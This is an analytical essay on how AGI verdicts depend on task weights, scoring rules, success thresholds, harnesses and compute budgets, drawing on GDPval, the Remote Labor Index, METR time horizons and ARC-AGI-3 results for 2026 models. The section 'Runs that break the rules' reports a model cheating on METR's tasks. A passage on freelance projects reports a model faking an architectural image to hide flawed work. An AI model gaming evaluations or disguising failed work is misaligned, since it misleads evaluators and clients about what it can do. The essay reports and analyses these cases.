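Some conclusions don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so it comes out ahead or level whatever the weights are. More importantly, Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%. A weighted mean reaches 100% only if every ability with any weight has full marks, so their verdict that GPT-5 is not an AGI survives any change of weights that leaves one of its eight weak spots with some weight. The definition is a worst-case criterion, and the weights matter only for statements about how close a system is. (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) keeps the ten abilities but proposes an alternative to averaging them.)

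If full marks are required, no single person is likely to pass. The sample questions include an integral, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. A doctor who has forgotten calculus would lose two points and, on a literal reading, would not be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined knowledge of all such people, so a pass mark set at the score of a typical well-educated adult would fit their definition better. That mark would probably be below 100%, and the weights would then again affect whether a system passes.

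### What "economically valuable work" adds

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing each step. The ability-based definition has no clear counterpart to this autonomy requirement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out autonomous agency without stating whether performing well when prompted is enough.

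Human work also seems to provide weights for the tasks, because the economy already puts a price on each one. If employers pay more for planning than for rhythm, planning counts for more, and nobody has to settle the question by argument. But someone still has to collect a sample of work and turn the prices into a score. Two research groups did this within weeks of each other in 2025 and got results that were very far apart.

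Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) are researchers at OpenAI, so their *GDPval* is the nearest thing to the company's own test of its definition. They worked from the top down, starting with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector they looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified as predominantly digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. This left 44 of the 831 occupations for which they had wage data. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation based on their own work. A typical task comes with reference files and requires a document, spreadsheet, set of slides or something similar.

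In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), mainly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built a test from completed projects. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and removed those that didn't suit a standardised test. They then paid 358 freelancers for samples of past work, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240. Each project includes the original brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished product. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis.

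| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, of which experts graded 220 | 240 projects |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Excluded | Manual work, heavy reliance on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software, communication between people | Physical work, contact with other people, results that take time to appear, products that are hard to inspect in a browser |
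| Judges | Experts in the occupation, who compare unlabelled results | Trained evaluators and subject experts, who compare the AI's result with the freelancer's |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the professional's result | At least as good as the freelancer's result, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

Results on GDPval made AI look close to matching professionals at valuable work, while results on the Remote Labor Index made it look nowhere near. Different generations of models don't explain the gap, because both studies tested GPT-5. On GDPval it came behind Claude Opus 4.1 but excelled in accuracy, and on the Remote Labor Index it completed 1.7% of the projects, according to *Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University. Hendrycks is a senior author of the Remote Labor Index and the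 lead author of *A Definition of AGI*, so two papers published in the same month by overlapping groups gave GPT-5 57% for abilities and less than 2% for remote work.

Scores on the index have risen quickly since. In July 2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The agents in that round had better supporting software than earlier ones, so the models alone don't account for the rise. In November, Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) repeated Anthropic's published figures: 41.3% for its new Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company's figures about its own product deserve some caution, but even the lowest of these is about eight times the best score at launch.

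### Why the two tests disagreed

The projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long on average as the tasks in GDPval, and longer tasks give an AI more chances to go wrong. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, bases its popular "time horizon" measure on this idea. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The measure is useful only where longer tasks are reliably harder for the model. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, says that this pattern holds in areas such as programming but not on the Remote Labor Index.

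If so, length can't explain much of the gap, and a time horizon depends on the kind of task as well as the model. A model with a time horizon of 11.5 hours on freelance projects would complete at least half of the projects shorter than that. Half of the projects in the index are shorter, so the model would score at least 25%. No model in the July results reached 25%, so none had a horizon that long on freelance projects, however long its horizon was on software tasks.

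Context probably explains little of the gap between the two tests, because both supply it. Patwardhan and colleagues include everything a worker needs in the request, and they found that models did worse with less context. Mazeika and colleagues chose briefs and files that contain enough information to complete the project, and they excluded work that involves talking to a client. In most real jobs, working out what the task is takes effort, which is a reason to think that both scores overstate how well the models would do in those jobs.

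The kind of product seems to matter much more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own projects use 72 file types and include a lot of three-dimensional modelling, video and audio. The Decoder describes an architecture project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the building, though the underlying three-dimensional model was still flawed. A system that writes well but can't use design software will do well on GDPval and badly on these projects, for much the same reason that system X's results depended on the weights.

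The ranking within GDPval also varied by file type. GPT-5 did better on plain text, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, but a version of GDPval with more plain-text tasks might well have put GPT-5 first.

The two tests' pass marks are probably close in practice, because both require the AI to do at least as well as a professional. The index also requires that a reasonable client would accept the result, which matters mainly when the professional's own work is poor. People judged the work on both tests. This probably kept the index's scores from being too generous, because when the researchers tried AI judges in 2026, the AI judges rated GPT-5.5's work almost three times too high.

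The disagreement extends beyond these two tests. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had results on at least five collections of tasks meant to resemble work.

| Test | What it contains | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Tasks that the staff of Epoch AI do regularly | 65% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Workflows with many steps | 41.4% |
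| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 20.8% |

The first, third and fourth figures come from OpenAI through Business Standard, the second from Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, and the last from Hinchcliffe. If "most" means more than half, Astra passes three of the tests and fails two, but this is not a fair reading of the Charter because several of the tests don't compare the model with a person. The 65% from Hong and colleagues, for instance, is the average share of a marking scheme that Astra satisfied. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, none of which met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The table shows that "does well at real work" does not yet have a single meaning.

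The size of the gap between two models also depends on the test. According to Hinchcliffe, Fable 5.2 scores about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Astra about 169, with overlapping margins of error. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 completes twice as many projects as Astra.

### Several prices for the same work

Both tests use wages or prices to choose or describe tasks, but neither weights its headline score by them. In GDPval, total wages helped decide which occupations to include, but every included occupation has the same number of tasks, so the smallest of the 44 counts as much as the largest. In the Remote Labor Index, a logo that cost $50 would count as much as a design job that cost $10,000.

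Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", which weights each project by what the freelancer charged. This figure can differ widely from the automation rate. The average project cost about $633 but the median was $200, so an agent that completed exactly the cheaper half of the projects would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most 16% of the money.

Physical work raises the same problem on a larger scale, because both tests leave it out. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three quarters of the physical tasks in the US, at least in limited settings, and that these tasks make up 34% of working hours, so physical work as a whole must account for at least that much. If "most economically valuable work" means more than half of all working hours, a system with no body would have to outperform people on at least 76% of non-physical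 work. If "three quarters" refers to working time, physical work takes up about 45% of all hours, and the 76% rises to about 91%.

Counting wages instead of hours would make this easier. Anthropic finds that the workers most exposed to robots are paid less than others, so physical work is probably a smaller share of wages than of hours. Neither measure counts unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, and neither does GDP.

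"Outperform" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to skill alone or take cost into account. An employer would have no economic reason to use a robot that matches a person's skill at ten times the price. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

### When the weights move

A deeper objection to using human work as the standard is that the work changes as machines take it over. Suppose an economy's spending on coding, writing and physical planning matches the first set of weights from the opening section, under which X passes. Employers then use X for most coding and writing. The price of both falls, people move into physical planning, and spending comes to match the second set of weights, under which X fails. By this standard, X stops being generally intelligent because people used it, even though its abilities have not changed.

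There is some evidence that weights move in this way. Anthropic reports that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs more exposed to robots than in others, though other changes in the economy may account for part of this correlation. Anthropic also estimates that each year robots become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't, which compounds over 50 years to about 64% of the work they couldn't do at the start.

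Spending can shift toward the tasks machines can do. If the price of software halves and people buy three times as much, spending on it rises by 50%. A machine that makes coding cheaper could therefore increase the weight given to coding. The weights depend on how customers respond to lower prices, which is not a fact about the machine's abilities.

One reply is to fix the date. GDPval already uses 2024 figures for GDP and wages, and the meaning of "outperforms people at most of the work that Americans did for pay in 2024" won't change. Mazeika and colleagues do something similar with "autoflation", which measures how much the total cost of a fixed set of projects, at their original prices, falls when AI does every project it can do for less. For a $200 project and a $1,000 project, if an AI could do only the smaller one, for $20, the total would fall from $1,200 to $1,020, or by 15%.

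A fixed bundle of tasks gives a definite answer but gradually stops representing what people do. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, because societies have shifted their priorities away from growing food. A test weighted for a farming society might give modern farm machines a high score and a language model a low one, and few people today would accept that as a measure of general intelligence.

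Lupyan's remark also applies to definitions based on abilities. He thinks intelligence tests reflect a culture's values at a particular time, and the general knowledge questions in *A Definition of AGI* include current affairs and popular culture. Still, reasoning and memory have probably changed much less than the job market, so a list of abilities should stay usable longer than a list of jobs.

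A defender of the work standard could also require success under more than one year's weights, which form a class of distributions. X would fail this test, while Y, which is equally good at all three tasks, would pass. The test would rule out systems that only do what has just become cheap. But including more years requires a system to be good at more kinds of work, and somebody has to decide how far back to go and whether to include work that nobody does any more.

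## How the scoring rule and the resource limits change the verdict

People who agree on the tasks and their weights can still reach opposite verdicts on a system. The verdict also depends on how they combine the scores, how reliable the system must be, whether breaking a rule counts as failing, and how much computing power and supporting software they allow.

### How far strength can make up for weakness

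Suppose the three tasks from the opening section count equally. X scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and Y scores 0.6 on each.

| Aggregation rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean (multiply the three scores and take the cube root) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean (average the reciprocals and invert the result) | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 |

X leads under the arithmetic mean, and Y leads under the other three scoring rules. With a pass mark of 0.55, X counts as "general" only under the arithmetic mean.

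An aggregation rule determines how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Under the arithmetic mean, X could offset a loss of 0.1 on physical planning by gaining 0.1 on coding. Under the geometric mean, if its physical planning score halved, its coding score would have to double from 0.9 to 1.8, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 1. Under the minimum, no improvement in coding would help.

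The best rule depends partly on whether tasks come up separately or together. Suppose the scores are success rates. If each job needs one of the three skills, chosen at random, X completes 63% of jobs and Y completes 60%. If every job needs all three skills, and success at one is independent of success at the others, X completes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 14%, and Y completes 22%. The geometric mean always ranks systems in the same order as this product. An employer who hands out separate errands could therefore prefer X, while one who needs finished projects could prefer Y.

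### A range of means

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean for their ten-ability profile. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati objects that this lets a system look general although it lacks an essential ability altogether. He uses a family of means,

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores and *p* sets how much compensation the rule allows. The arithmetic mean has *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean has *p* = −1. The geometric mean is the limit as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum is the limit as *p* falls without end. X and Y tie at a *p* of about 0.66. Rather than choose one value, Fourati averages M(*p*) over the range from −1 to 1.

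| | Arithmetic | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric | Harmonic | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives GPT-5 57%, one point lower.)

Nearly all of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for storing long-term memories. On the published scores, its other nine abilities have a geometric mean of 58%, close to their arithmetic mean of 63%. Including the zero would make the geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny constant, one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5's 16% depends on that choice, since a constant of one hundredth would give about 39% and one billionth would give about 8%.

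Raising the floor from one millionth to one hundredth would also raise the overall score from 24% to about 36%. Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. On that reading, one millionth seems much too small, because the published profile scores each ability out of ten.

He also simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. This would add three points to the arithmetic mean but raise the overall score from 24% to about 55%. Someone who thinks a mind without lasting memory is barely general may welcome so large a jump, but its size depends on the floor and on the range of *p*. Averaging only over *p* from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 a starting score of about 46%.

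Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the 24% that GPT-5 gets under the measure than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect a percentage of puzzles solved to match a percentage of human abilities.

Under a geometric mean, the total can change if one averages the components of the ten abilities instead of the abilities themselves. An arithmetic mean gives the same total either way, as long as each component keeps its share of the weight. For example, GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning under the arithmetic mean, even though it scores zero on adaptation, a component with a tenth of the weight. The weighted geometric mean of the same components is only 19%.

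Fourati's second example uses 17 benchmark scores from Google's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro. None of the scores is zero, so the floor doesn't matter. With equal weights, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 leads Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the arithmetic mean, 58.2% to 56.5%, but Claude leads by the geometric mean, 42.3% to 39.7%. These are real systems in the position of X and Y. The reversal depends on one test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads by both means. Gemini 3 Pro came first at every value of *p* in Fourati's range, so disagreement about compensation doesn't affect its lead on these benchmarks.

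### Succeeding half the time or four times in five

METR's time horizons depend on a required success rate. In a post on its statistical choices, METR (2026) models a system's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as

P = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is then *h* divided by 4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is a little over one hour. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, relays METR's figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

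The required success rate can also change which model is ahead. According to tdo, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon before GPT-5, at 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record of 20 minutes. These gaps are small, and METR (2026) warns that its estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction.

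METR adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. If GPT-5's curve held at that success rate, its 98% horizon would be about 70 seconds. That figure is only an illustration, since METR says that estimating horizons at 99% or above would require much larger and better sets of tasks, with around 300 very varied tasks of each length and almost none of them faulty.

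A 50% success rate can also mean different things. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could identify the tasks it always completes in advance could rely on it fairly safely for about a third of the work, but would otherwise have to check everything.

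When the curve is used as an aggregation rule, a system can succeed at more tasks and still get a lower score. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so failures on very easy tasks make it flatter, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks. None of the means in the earlier table can fall when a score rises.

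These horizons also depend on how the evaluator recognises success. Most of the tasks in METR's suite have clear criteria that a program can check. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole.

METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Results were much poorer where people had to judge the outcome. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation differs from writing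 software, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, but it suggests that a horizon of a working week applies mainly to work that a program can score.

### Runs that break the rules

A system can pass a test by doing something the instructions forbid. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. Its estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the runs with cheating.

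| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its behaviour are the same in every row, but the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, a gap that size would take about a year and a half of progress.

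METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This suits a client who would reject the work, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a run that cheated might have succeeded without cheating. Leaving those runs out avoids guessing, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes measures whether the model can get a passing result by any means, which might interest someone worried about misuse but not someone using it to write software.

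METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Two of them are far above 16 hours, the point beyond which it calls its tasks unreliable. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its best rivals. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator might get a different horizon by rewriting them, even with the same tasks and the same rule for counting cheats.

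### One model, two harnesses

To play a game or edit a file, a language model needs a harness, which is software that gives it the task, stores its memory and carries out its actions. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize published the scores and the cost of each run in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

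| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
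| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

In the Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

The harness also changes how much reasoning effort matters. Scores vary by 45 points with reasoning effort under the Standard harness, but by only about three under the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. A researcher's conclusion about whether Astra needs to reason at length to solve these games would therefore depend on which harness they used.

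ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare companies' models because every model gets the same minimal interface. If each company supplied its own interface, a difference in scores could come from the models or from the software around them. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

OpenAI had argued against this kind of harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its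 models to work with these features and includes them in its products.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the argument is strong. Under an identical interface, a model that learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more than one that learned to write good notes. The people who tested the games could also remember what they had just been thinking. But the adapter score can't show that Astra is better than a rival that has only run under the Standard harness. The Standard score seems better for comparing models under the same conditions, and the adapter score for predicting what a customer will get from OpenAI's own products.

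OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. Under the Standard harness, the rise was from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still very large. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports both of Astra's scores, but it repeats the claim that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels without mentioning that this result comes from the adapter runs.

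Tools raise the same issue. ARC Prize also tested Astra with the ability to write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other programs for particular games. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player needs, because they show how much experience of the game it took to learn. It doesn't count money, and comparing costs with people would require deciding what to count as the human cost. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, but it estimates that the energy their brains used would have cost 0.067 cents as electricity. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

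A spending limit can remove a system from consideration. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits the display to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every Astra run in the table cost more than that, so on a strict reading none of them would qualify.

### How much computing the system may use

Most evaluations stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with much larger limits than usual. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and compared the results with what the same runs had achieved by the usual stopping point.

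| Benchmark | Usual limit | Larger limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

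The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, but the same budget does affect benchmarks differently. If an evaluator gave every task 64,000 tokens, medical scores would be close to their ceiling, while scores on expert questions could still rise a lot with more tokens. A weighted mean of the two would therefore understate ability on expert questions but not in medicine.

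The usual limit on SWE-Bench Pro is already generous, so the small gain there doesn't show that computing power is unimportant for software. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, where most of these researchers work, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%.

Feedback counts as a resource too. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the evaluator told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first answer or only the last, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who has to act on the final answer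 would want only that answer scored.

Larger budgets tend to help newer models more, so the choice of budget affects both comparisons between models and estimates of progress. AISI measured 80% time horizons on a set of cybersecurity tasks. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

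AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the evaluator records a failure when the model may only have run out of tokens. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert around 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that shows performance at every token budget, instead of a single score, so that readers can find the figure for their own budget. But two models' curves can cross, and a model can fall short of the required mark at 2.5 million tokens and pass it at 50 million. Anyone who calls a model "general" based on such a curve still has to say how many tokens it may use.

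## What the dispute changes for announcements, forecasts and contracts

A researcher can publish a curve of results and let readers apply their own pass mark, but announcements, forecasts and contracts about AGI all rely on a single yes-or-no answer to whether a system qualifies. The importance of the choices a definition leaves open depends on how people use that answer.

### Two announcements without a test

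On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, but ended the briefing with the line quoted in Axios's headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's official account didn't use the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), and its launch posts listed benchmark results.

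The AGI Society found no definition, test or threshold in Huang's or Brockman's statement. The Next Web agrees about Huang but thinks Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as systems "generally smarter than humans". The charter's standard is instead outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A system could beat most people at mathematics and programming and still be unable to do most paid work. Even if Brockman did mean "generally smarter", "generally" doesn't specify which tasks count.

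Huang had been more specific in March, when the podcast host Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered "I think it's now". He added that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last, and he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*).

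Fridman's test has one task, much like the one-task distributions in Majumdar's proofs. Few AI researchers accept it, as Fortune (2026) points out, because building a company might not require the full range of human skills. But people can check whether anyone has passed it. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the technology analyst Gil Luria says the idea remains hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, builds such a business. Huang's September post didn't mention this test or any other, so nobody could check it the same way. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that Huang had recently called the term AGI effectively meaningless.

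Nvidia sold the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and it had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The Next Web rightly says that this doesn't make the claim false. But it is a reason to want a definition, because no test result can count against a claim without one. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

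### Astra and the tests researchers have proposed

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. The tests include Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to produce something its designers can't explain from the machine's design. In others, the machine has to make coffee, study as a student, or do the jobs people do.

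For many of these tests, nobody has the relevant evidence. The society's entries for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test cite earlier GPT models because it had no results for Astra itself. It also warns that Astra had not been directly evaluated on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. It does have OpenAI's own figures, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

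A missing test result limits what anyone can conclude about a system, even though it doesn't count as a zero. Suppose a system averages 70% on tests that carry half the weight, and nobody has run the other half. Its overall score could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. If the pass mark were 60%, the available results wouldn't establish whether the system is general.

Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society points out that abilities shown by several systems don't all belong to one of them. If they did, a company could claim to have a general system by adding together the results of specialist systems that nobody had connected.

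One of the tests in the comparison is a list of ten tasks from a bet that Marcus made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, at the end of 2024. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing at Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that by 6 September he thought Astra might manage one or two. Both figures are Marcus's own estimates.

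Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard tangible. It is a poor guide, because very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he helped develop the well-educated adult definition and then turned to the list when Huang made his claim. The list is older than the definition, which came out in October 2025, so Marcus didn't invent a harder test in response to Astra. But Forrester is right that the two standards differ, and that a system could meet the definition without completing eight of the tasks.

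ARC Prize, whose games are the source of Astra's most widely quoted score, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the real world. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

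Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published after OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy "prompt optimization". In the ARC-AGI-3 result, the adapter changed how the model kept its earlier reasoning, which "prompt optimization" doesn't describe well. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Under a definition based on work, however, doing an expert's work faster would count in Astra's favour.

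The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the well-educated adult standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His example was an earlier model, GPT-5.6, which moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify but needed three hours of supervision. The table shows how much the verdict in September 2026 depended on the standard.

| Standard | Verdict | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
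| Doing things it wasn't directly trained to do | Met by 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig |
| Building a company worth $1 billion | Still hypothetical | Luria |
| Completing at least eight of ten listed tasks | Perhaps one or two | Marcus |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not claimed | ARC Prize |
| Matching a well-educated adult | Not met | Halperin |

These people disagree about some facts, such as how much creativity Astra has. But most of the rows could be correct at the same time, because they are about different questions.

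### Looking for effects instead of abilities

Investors have a reason to care about AI whether or not it is called AGI. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company that does much of its business with OpenAI, rose by 15%. Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor signal of AGI because they reflect too many other things, including how much competition will reduce profits.

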